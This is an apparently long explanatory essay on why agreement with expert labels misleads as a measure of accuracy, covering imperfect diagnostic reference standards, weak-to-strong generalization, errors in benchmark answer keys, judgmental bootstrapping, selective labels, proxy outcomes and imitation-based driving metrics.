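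In this example, if nobody can predict which dermatologists will dissent, a system can agree with a randomly chosen one at most 70% of the time. This limits agreement but not accuracy, since a system could still be right about every mole that most dermatologists get wrong. High agreement between experts does not prove that they are accurate either. Two independent experts who are each right in only 10% of cases would also agree in 82% of cases, and experts who learned the same mistake in training may agree even more often.

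### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Researchers who assess diagnostic tests have studied the same problem as "imperfect reference standards". They usually measure accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference, test A, produces no false positives but misses half of all infections.

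Of 1,000 people in the example, 200 have the disease. Test A finds 100 of them. A new test finds 160, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 80 of the 100 people test A found, so its apparent sensitivity, measured against test A, is also 80%. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among the infected, the new test finds 96 of those 100 and only 64 of the 100 test A missed. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, although its true sensitivity is still 80%. The new test's specificity, however, appears too low. With independent errors, a true specificity of 90% appears to be 82%, because infections that only the new test catches count as false alarms.

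*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that errors in the reference commonly make a test look worse than it is if they are independent of the test's errors, and better if the two are strongly correlated. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* covers the case where both the new test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable readings. Without correction, estimates of sensitivity and specificity are too low, by an amount that depends on how common the abnormality is and on kappa, a measure of how far experts agree beyond chance. The paper recommends having several experts read the same data to estimate kappa directly.

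*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* found this kind of understatement in real data from 623 patient samples and five tests for campylobacter, a bacterial infection of the gut. The usual reference test, growing the bacteria in a culture, misses some infections. Using culture as the reference made every other test look less sensitive and less specific than it was. A statistical model that did not treat culture as the truth estimated the sensitivity of the two best tests at 98.5% and 97.2%.

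When choosing between two tests, it matters more to know which is more accurate than to know exactly how accurate each one is. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference often had little effect on the estimated difference between two tests. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. A comparison between a system trained on an expert's labels and one trained on outcomes is likely to meet that condition.

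Statistical corrections also help least when a new test's errors depend on the reference's. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that every correction method it tried performed poorly in this case; those methods assume the errors are independent. Latent class models, the kind used for campylobacter, treat the true diagnosis as unknown and infer each test's accuracy from how several tests agree. They can allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to specify which tests share them and how, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* warns that this choice matters. Agreement data alone cannot always distinguish two accurate tests from two tests that make the same mistakes.

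Researchers in digital pathology call this problem the gold standard paradox. Laboratories want software partly because pathologists' visual estimates vary, yet they validate the software against those same estimates. In *Comparing non-machine learning vs. machine learning methods for Ki67 scoring*, the reference was a single pathologist's count of tumour cells that carry a marker of cell division. Her two counts, made six months apart, differed little, and the researchers used the second. This consistency suggests that she made few careless errors, but it doesn't rule out that she misjudged a certain kind of cell both times.

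*Automated PD-L1 Scoring for Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Using Open-Source Software* compared software's scores for a protein on lung tumours with the average of several pathologists' scores. The two fell on opposite sides of a 50% threshold in 16 cases, and the software's score was lower in all of them. Measured against the average, the software's sensitivity was 71%, below that of individual pathologists. The software could be scoring too low, or pathologists as a group could be scoring too high, and the comparison can't show which. If the average included each pathologist's own scores, the comparison also favoured the individual pathologists over the software.

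An independent physical measurement can show whether an automated method or the experts it disagrees with are more accurate. *An automated A-value measurement tool for accurate cochlear duct length estimation* tests a method for measuring a dimension of the inner ear, which micro-CT can measure far more finely than a person reading an ordinary scan. Compared with micro-CT, the automated method was off by 2.7% on average, and manual measurements from an earlier study were off by 9.5%. The automated and manual results also differed significantly from each other. If the researchers had used the manual measurements as the reference, that difference would have counted against the more accurate method.

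### Strong models trained by weaker ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a capable system trains on labels from a less capable supervisor. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems that outperform humans. They used a small language model in place of the expert. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. Because they had the correct answers, they could separately measure the student's accuracy, the supervisor's accuracy and the agreement between the two.

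The main measure in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student would score 90% after training on correct answers, a student that scores 75% after training on the supervisor's answers has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%.

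Even so, the students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. By the bound above, a student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is correct must make some mistakes.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once, the pattern that Karwowski and colleagues explained geometrically. On the language datasets, stopping at the highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. A developer without correct answers would have to choose the stopping point by fit to the supervisor's labels, and doing so lost 10 of those points. On the reward-model data, stopping at the best point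 gained about 5 points over training to the end.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. An evaluator who scored these students by agreement with their supervisor would have preferred the less accurate version.

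Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, but this encouraging result may not carry over to human experts. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were not specifically trained to imitate small models, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may reproduce human errors much more easily. The students' original training data may also have included similar tasks with human-quality answers.

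Later work has mostly tried to explain the gains or to limit the copying. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse a simplified model in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises successfully or ends up guessing too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts existing theories by whether they assume that the student has greater capacity than its teacher, is trained under different constraints, or stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives a theory that relies on stopping early, in which the student learns the useful part of the teacher's predictions while the student's other parameters hardly change. *The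 Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) emphasises that weak labels can draw out knowledge the student already has. In all of these accounts, the student outperforms its supervisor only because it doesn't match the supervisor completely.

The practical follow-ups agree that plain imitation is a problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong models overfit to wrong labels, and that discarding those labels can lower the quality of the question set and leave the strong model worse at hard questions. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and on two mathematical benchmarks it recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that copying a weaker model directly limits the student and damages abilities it already has. It trains the student on the difference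 between a stronger and a weaker model, so the student learns the direction of improvement without acquiring those models' limits. According to *Allspark* (2026), several recent methods likewise transfer a change that the weak model has learned rather than its whole behaviour.

### Wrong answers in benchmark keys

An answer key written by experts is also an expert reference, and its error rate limits what a correct system can score. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote across dozens of subjects. Before accepting a question, the organisers tried it on leading language models and rejected it if the models got it right, meaning that they matched the writer's answer.

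Removing the questions that models answer in line with the key makes wrong keys more common among those that remain. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and that the models match the key on 80% of the sound questions and on none of the faulty ones. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21% before human reviewers see the questions. This is a Goodhart effect because the organisers select for difficulty, and a question with a wrong key passes as difficult when a correct answer to it is marked wrong.

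Independent audits found substantial error rates. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a laboratory that develops AI for science, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading in light of published research. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

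Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole benchmark. They confirmed 668 questions as sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. One clear error concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The answer key put the rate below 1, on the grounds that different computing routines on a graphics processor give slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the theory would have lost the mark.

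Zhai and colleagues also scored language models on text-only questions before and after the revisions. In these results, "revised questions" are those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original (%) | All questions, after revision (%) | Revised questions, original (%) | Revised questions, after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
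| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

The four models kept the same order on the full set, but GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the revised questions. There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and they used language models to flag suspicious answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process was more likely to catch errors in the answer key when the models disagreed with the key than when they agreed with it.

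Experts also make mistakes in mathematics, although its answers are easier to check than most. FrontierMath is a set of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. This result matches the formula for independent errors and suggests that models seldom made the same mistakes as the mathematicians.

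Errors in an answer key matter most near the top of the scale. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong and that a system rarely matches them, so its score is about 0.9 times its accuracy. A system with an accuracy of 30% scores 27%, and the faulty key accounts for only 3 of the 73 points it loses. A system with an accuracy of 99% scores 89%, and the key accounts for 10 of the 11 points it loses. Developers who study the second system's remaining failures will mostly be studying mistakes in the key. They may also conclude that progress has stalled when the system has few correctly keyed questions left to improve on.

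If the answer key was wrong for a third of FrontierMath's original problems, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%. On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main tiers and 88% on the hardest. Any system that scores well above the share of correct answers in a key must be reproducing some of the wrong ones, perhaps because the key leaked into its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. Faulty tests in coding benchmarks have a similar effect.

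### Pooling and adjudicating experts

Nobody has to rely on one expert. A hospital can ask three dermatologists and take the majority answer, or have a panel discuss the cases on which they disagree. Taking the majority answer works very well when the experts' errors are independent. For example, if there are two possible answers and each expert is right in 90% of cases, the majority is right in 97.2% of cases with three experts and 99.1% with five.

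Now suppose that 6% of cases mislead every expert, and that each expert makes independent slips in another 4%. Each expert is still right in 90% of cases. A majority of three is right in about 93.5%, and adding more experts cannot raise this above 94%. A perfect system agrees with the three-expert panel in about 93.5% of cases, but a system that has learned the experts' shared errors can score higher.

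Pooling the experts' answers makes the reference much more accurate, but the errors that remain are the easiest for a system to learn. In this example, shared errors made up 60% of each expert's mistakes, but they make up more than 90% of the panel's. These errors are easier to learn than random slips because every expert makes them on the same kind of case, so a system can predict them.

Adjudication has a similar weakness when the panel discusses only cases its members disagree on, because a mistake they all make never comes up. The typhoid example also includes a composite reference that combines test A with a second imperfect test, B. The new test's true sensitivity is 80%. Measured against this composite, its sensitivity appears to be 52.5% when all errors are independent, but 75.4% when its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with those of test B. The second estimate is closer only because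 the shared errors happen to offset another bias.

Humanity's Last Exam went through several rounds of review, first by graduate-level reviewers and then by organisers and further experts. Even so, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the published answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count. How accurate the answer key appears therefore depends partly on how reviewers' opinions are combined. Zhai and colleagues used outside specialists, language models and a final panel, but still could not settle 689 questions.

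How much a panel of experts helps depends on why its members err. It works well against miscounted cells, copying errors and lapses of attention, because several people seldom make these mistakes on the same case. It does little about errors caused by a misleading photograph or a mistaken doctrine that all the members learned in training. Finding those errors requires evidence from a different source, such as a biopsy, a micro-CT scan or a formal proof.

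## When a model of the expert outperforms the expert

Averaging several experts' judgments removes most of their careless errors, and a statistical formula can do something similar with only one expert. An analyst records the facts the expert had in each case and the conclusion she reached, then fits a simple formula that predicts her conclusions from those facts. The expert may judge the same case differently on two days because she is tired or distracted, but the formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a formula judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. Judgmental bootstrapping is the strongest argument for fitting systems to experts, because the formula is often more accurate than the expert even though the analyst built it without using the correct answers.

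### Clinicians, students and simple formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on a task that many clinicians considered too subtle for a simple formula. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each read 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated every patient from least to most psychotic. All the patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

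The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models averaged 0.31. In 25 of the 29 pairs, the model was more accurate than the psychologist, and the other four psychologists beat their models by no more than about 0.01. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72% of the time.

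The gain was small, and both correlations were low. The diagnoses also came from clinicians, though they drew on more information than the profiles alone, so the target in this study was partly an expert judgement.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports a second case, from his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. In 1969, faculty members rated 111 graduate students on a scale from "dropped out of the program in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's average ratings of these students when they applied correlated only 0.19 with the later ratings, while a model of the committee reached 0.25. The committee's figure is based on just 23 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

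Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then asked how much of the models' success came from the judges' weights. For each of five tasks, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each cue (a recorded fact) raised or lowered the prediction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the target.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
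|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both. Formulas that count the same cues in the same direction tend to give similar results. For example, if two cues are unrelated, a sum that doubles the first has a correlation of 0.80 with a sum that doubles the second. The judges' exact weights therefore added little to the models beyond the choice of cues and their directions.

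Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did. If Dawes is right, scoring an AI system by how closely it matches an expert's final verdict rewards it for matching the part of her work that she does least well.

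### The lens model equation

Whether a model beats its expert depends on what it leaves out. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement as a lens, in which a judge perceives the target only through a set of cues. In 1964, Ledyard Tucker gave the standard form of an equation that splits the judge's accuracy into parts. Suppose that a dermatologist rates how dangerous moles are, and that the records contain each mole's diameter, colour and outline. An analyst fits two weighted sums of these cues, one to the true danger and one to her ratings. The equation is

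r = γ · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²).

- r is the correlation between her ratings and the true danger.
- Re is the correlation between the true danger and the weighted sum that predicts it best. It measures how predictable the target is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between her ratings and the weighted sum that predicts them best. It is high if she combines the cues in a steady, additive way.
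- γ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high if she weights the cues roughly as she should.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders, which are the parts of the true danger and of her ratings that the weighted sums miss.

The equation has only two terms because least-squares fitting leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both weighted sums. Her ratings can therefore correlate with the danger only if the two sums correlate with each other or the two remainders do. Each square root is the standard deviation of one remainder when the ratings and the danger are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

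The weighted sum fitted to her ratings correlates with the true danger at γ · Re. The equation reduces to this value if she applies her weights with perfect consistency, because Rs is then 1 and the second term is zero.

Let Re = 0.7, γ = 0.8, Rs = 0.75 and C = 0.1. The first term is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42. The second is 0.1 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.05, so her ratings have a correlation of 0.47 with the true danger. The model of her ratings has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If C were 0.6, the second term would be 0.28 and her correlation would rise to 0.70, while the model's would stay at 0.56.

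The next table adds the weighted sum fitted directly to the true danger. Its correlation with her ratings is γ · Rs, or 0.60.

| System | Correlation with the expert | Correlation with the truth, C = 0.1 | Correlation with the truth, C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of her ratings | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Weighted sum fitted to her ratings | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the truth | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

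When C is 0.1, ranking the three systems by similarity to the expert puts them in reverse order of performance. When C is 0.6, the perfect copy performs as well as the formula fitted to the truth, and the model of the expert performs worst.

### Noise or knowledge

The model beats the expert when γ · Re · (1 − Rs) is greater than C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²). The left side is what she loses by applying her own weights inconsistently. The right side is what she gains from everything the weighted sum can't express. She may know, for example, that a dark colour matters only when the outline is ragged, or the patient may have told her that the mole has changed. She outperforms the model only if enough of what it leaves out of her ratings is knowledge rather than noise. In the example, the two sides are equal when C is about 0.30.

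Both outcomes occur in Goldberg's data. A typical psychologist had an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08, and the model was better. Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, which raised Rs to 0.89 and C to 0.13. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of it correlated 0.33. Modelling no longer helped because averaging had already removed most of the noise and kept what the psychologists knew. In one of the seven groups of patients, individual psychologists also beat their models, with an average correlation of 0.20 against 0.13. C was 0.19 in that group, higher than in any other.

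A large remainder may also mean that the analyst built the model badly. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly and their models about 72%. This was the only published exception Dawes knew of to the finding that models of experts outperform the experts. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modeled. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their models.

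The perfect copy in the example reproduces even the expert's lapses. A system trained on her past ratings usually can't do this for new moles, because nothing in the records predicts when her attention will wander. Training on expert labels therefore removes some noise, even when the developer uses a flexible neural network instead of a weighted sum. The network can still learn any mistake that the expert makes consistently. In a passage that Goldberg quotes, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned that if judges share misconceptions about which information matters, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. Pooling a hospital's experts doesn't remove these shared errors either.

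### What the meta-analyses found

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, a 1981 review, concluded that bootstrapping would improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Later evidence supports a small average gain, but mostly for people with little experience.

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens-model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers (the 2008 journal version has 249 tasks). In the working paper, people's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the target, and models of those judgements averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 in tasks with novices and 0.01 in the 27 tasks with experts. C, the correlation between the residuals of the linear models of the judge and the target, averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. This suggests that more of what the models left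 out was knowledge when the judges were experts.

Even the models' small advantage over experts may be an overestimate. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as γ · Re and note that only a test on new cases can really establish it. Most of their tasks also came from laboratories, where experimenters often built the target so that a weighted sum would capture everything predictable about it. Many of these papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero.

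Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies that gave judges feedback. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the models' average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the confidence interval for experts, from −0.07 to 0.10, includes zero. They report that the models won on 42 of the 52 tasks, but their task-by-task figures, rounded to two decimals, show 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. The models lost to clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests and polygraph examiners judging who had told the truth, among others, and four of the ties were in weather forecasting.

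After correcting for measurement error and similar problems, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimate a much larger average advantage of 0.23, but for a smaller set of tasks that isn't directly comparable. Across all their analyses, they found no clear evidence that the advantage depends on expertise. The case for modelling a novice or an inconsistent judge is therefore strong, but it is weaker for a seasoned expert.

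### Training on outcomes instead

Goldberg recommended bootstrapping only when outcomes are unavailable. Otherwise, a developer can fit a system directly to the outcomes and avoid the expert's misconceptions as well as her noise. In his data, the best weighted sum for predicting the diagnoses reached 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the average model of a psychologist. But fitting to outcomes requires enough cases. At Oregon, weights fitted to half of the students' later ratings reached only 0.38 on the other half, below the 0.48 for equal weights. Dawes advises having at least 15 to 20 cases for each cue before relying on fitted weights.

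Hospitals and courts now hold enough records to train models on outcomes instead of expert judgments. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, compared the two kinds of label for knee arthritis. Radiologists usually grade its severity from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which could mean that their pain has causes outside the knee or that the scale misses something inside it. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on thousands of patients' X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade.

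The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions for 43%. Since the network worked from the X-rays, much of the unexplained pain seems to come from features of the knee that the standard scale doesn't capture. Training a system to reproduce the grades would not have encouraged it to use those features, and using them would have lowered its score for similarity to the grades. Reported pain is also an imperfect measure of joint damage, but it is much closer than the grades to what patients want a doctor to treat.

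### Outcomes that only some cases have

Outcomes are often known only for the cases that an expert selected, a problem called selective labels. The earlier mole example assumed that biopsies settled all 100 cases, but a hospital mostly biopsies the moles that a dermatologist finds suspicious. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moles are cancerous and that she sends 100 for biopsy, including 40 of the cancers. A perfect system would flag all 50. If the hospital treats moles without a biopsy as benign, the 10 cancers she missed count as false alarms. If it scores only the moles with a biopsy, it leaves out those 10, and an otherwise perfect system that misses them gets the same score as the perfect one.

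Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem when they studied New York City bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the main legal question is whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. The records covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, but showed outcomes only for those the judges released. The researchers trained an algorithm on these outcomes. They couldn't simply score it on the jailed defendants, because judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the records, such as how they behaved in court.

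One of their solutions compares judges who differ in leniency but see similar defendants, because chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 800 of a similar 1,000. Starting from the lenient judge's 900, the algorithm jails the 100 it ranks as riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 800 are known because the lenient judge released them, so they can be compared directly with the outcomes of the stricter judge's 800. The method can test only decisions to jail more people than a lenient judge did, so it gives no information about defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

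In one policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm's ranking cut crime, including failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. An algorithm scored by its agreement with judges would have lost marks for recommending jail in these cases. The reductions are simulated, though, and judges may properly weigh things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these, including violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the gains could remain.

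Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied emergency doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack. The researchers used an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctors' decisions departed from it. Test results exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test, so they used later health records to check whether the doctors had known something that the algorithm didn't. Doctors tested many patients with a predictably low risk, who gained nothing from it. They also left many high-risk patients untested, and these patients later had high rates of serious events, including death.

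If the doctors had left those patients untested because of some reassuring sign that the records omit, the patients should have done well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared hospital shifts, since some shifts test more readily than others and patients don't choose which one they get. The results supported the same conclusion. The doctors seemed to rely on too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Such errors are systematic, so a model of the doctors' decisions would reproduce them.

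### When the outcome is also a proxy

Outcomes recorded in a database are often stand-ins too, though these studies may make them look like the answer. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted future health costs. Costs are a real outcome that no expert has to judge, and sicker patients usually cost more.

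However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Because the algorithm predicted costs accurately, it underestimated Black patients' needs, and better cost predictions would not have fixed this. At the score where the program automatically considered patients for extra care, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

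Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Even the second label depends on access to care, since a condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it. The stroke records described earlier had the same weakness. Surrogate endpoints in medical research, such as blood pressure measured in place of survival, have a related problem.

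## Many good answers, one expert reference

A similarity score can mislead when the expert reference records only one of several good answers, even if the reference contains no mistakes. Suppose a task has three equally good answers, A, B and C, and experts choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. For each case, the evaluator records one expert's choice. A system that always answers A agrees with the reference in 50% of cases. A system that gives the three answers in the same proportions as experts agrees in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%. A system that always answers C scores 20%, and one that finds a fourth answer better than all three scores 0%.

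The limits on accuracy in the earlier section assumed one right answer per case, so they don't apply here. The expert and the first three systems are right every time, yet agreement ranges from 20% to 50%, and collecting more cases would not bring the scores together. A system scores highest by always giving the most common answer. Training on agreement therefore tends to produce a system that varies its answers less than the experts do and has no incentive to look for the fourth answer.

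### The imitation premium

Driving has the same problem, since a car can often change lanes now or ten seconds later with equal safety. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) work out exactly what a system loses by choosing differently from the recorded driver. Most of them work at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They test planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed, in a simulator that starts from recorded traffic. The log is the recording of what the human driver did. An evaluator checks 25 rules at every time step, and a planner's score on each rule is the percentage of steps without a violation.

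A rule is log-coupled if its score can change when the log is swapped for a different one and everything that happened in the simulation, including the car's path, the other road users and the map, stays the same. Otherwise, it is log-independent. A rule against collisions is log-independent because it needs only the positions of the vehicles. A rule that the car must stay within 2.4 metres of where the human driver was at the same moment is log-coupled. "Follow the route" is log-coupled if the evaluator measures distance from the driver's recorded position, but log-independent if it measures distance from the assigned road.

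When the simulator replays the log, the car is exactly where the human driver was at every step, so it never violates a log-coupled rule and scores 100, the maximum. No planner can beat the replay on such a rule, however well it drives and however badly the human drove.

Let c be a planner's score on a rule, c* the replay's score and w the rule's weight in the overall score. The replay's lead over the planner is then

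sum over log-coupled rules of w(100 − c) + sum over log-independent rules of w(c* − c).

The first sum is the imitation premium, the part of the gap that comes only from differing from the recorded expert. It is never negative. The second sum compares the driving itself and can be positive or negative. Suppose all 25 rules have equal weight and two are log-coupled. A planner scores 90 on those two and half a point more than the replay on each of the other 23. Its imitation premium is 0.80 points and it gains 0.46 on the other rules, so it scores 0.34 points below the replay despite being better on every rule that doesn't depend on the log.

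Hajieghrary and colleagues also prove that a log-coupled rule can score two equally good drivers differently. Suppose the log shows a human driving down the middle of the first lane of a straight, empty two-lane road. One planner copies the log. Another drives down the middle of the second lane with the same speed, acceleration and steering. Every log-independent rule gives them the same score, but the second planner fails the log-coupled rule if the lanes are far enough apart.

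Hajieghrary and colleagues propose that a measure of driving quality should have imitation invariance, meaning that its value stays the same when someone replaces the log with any other drivable path that obeys the rules, while the planner's own driving stays fixed. Such a measure gives no premium for matching the log, but it can still be a bad measure. For example, a parked car can score very well on safety rules whichever log is used. The researchers therefore recommend adding a measure of progress along the assigned route, on which a planner that does nothing scores close to zero.

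### A test on 150 driving scenarios

The team then scored its own planner, W-SQP, on 150 scenarios of about 19 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, favouring complex scenes. The other simulated vehicles reacted to the planner. The team also ran two simpler planners on the same scenarios, one that reacts to the car ahead and one that generates 15 candidate plans and picks the best.

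| Planner | 16 safety and regulatory rules (%) | Two log-coupled rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| W-SQP | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Reactive planner | 91.8 | 33.0 |
| Planner that picks from 15 candidates | 91.5 | 67.9 |

On the 16 log-independent safety and regulatory rules, W-SQP differed from the replay by an average of −0.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.07 to 0.52. On the two log-coupled rules, the difference was −10.1 points. The reactive planner scored slightly better than the candidate-picking planner on safety and regulation, but less than half as high on resemblance to the human.

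With all 25 rules weighted equally, W-SQP was 1.04 points behind the replay, and the two log-coupled rules accounted for 78% of that gap. On this overall score, W-SQP did worse than the replay in 44 scenarios and better in 32. On the 16 safety and regulatory rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

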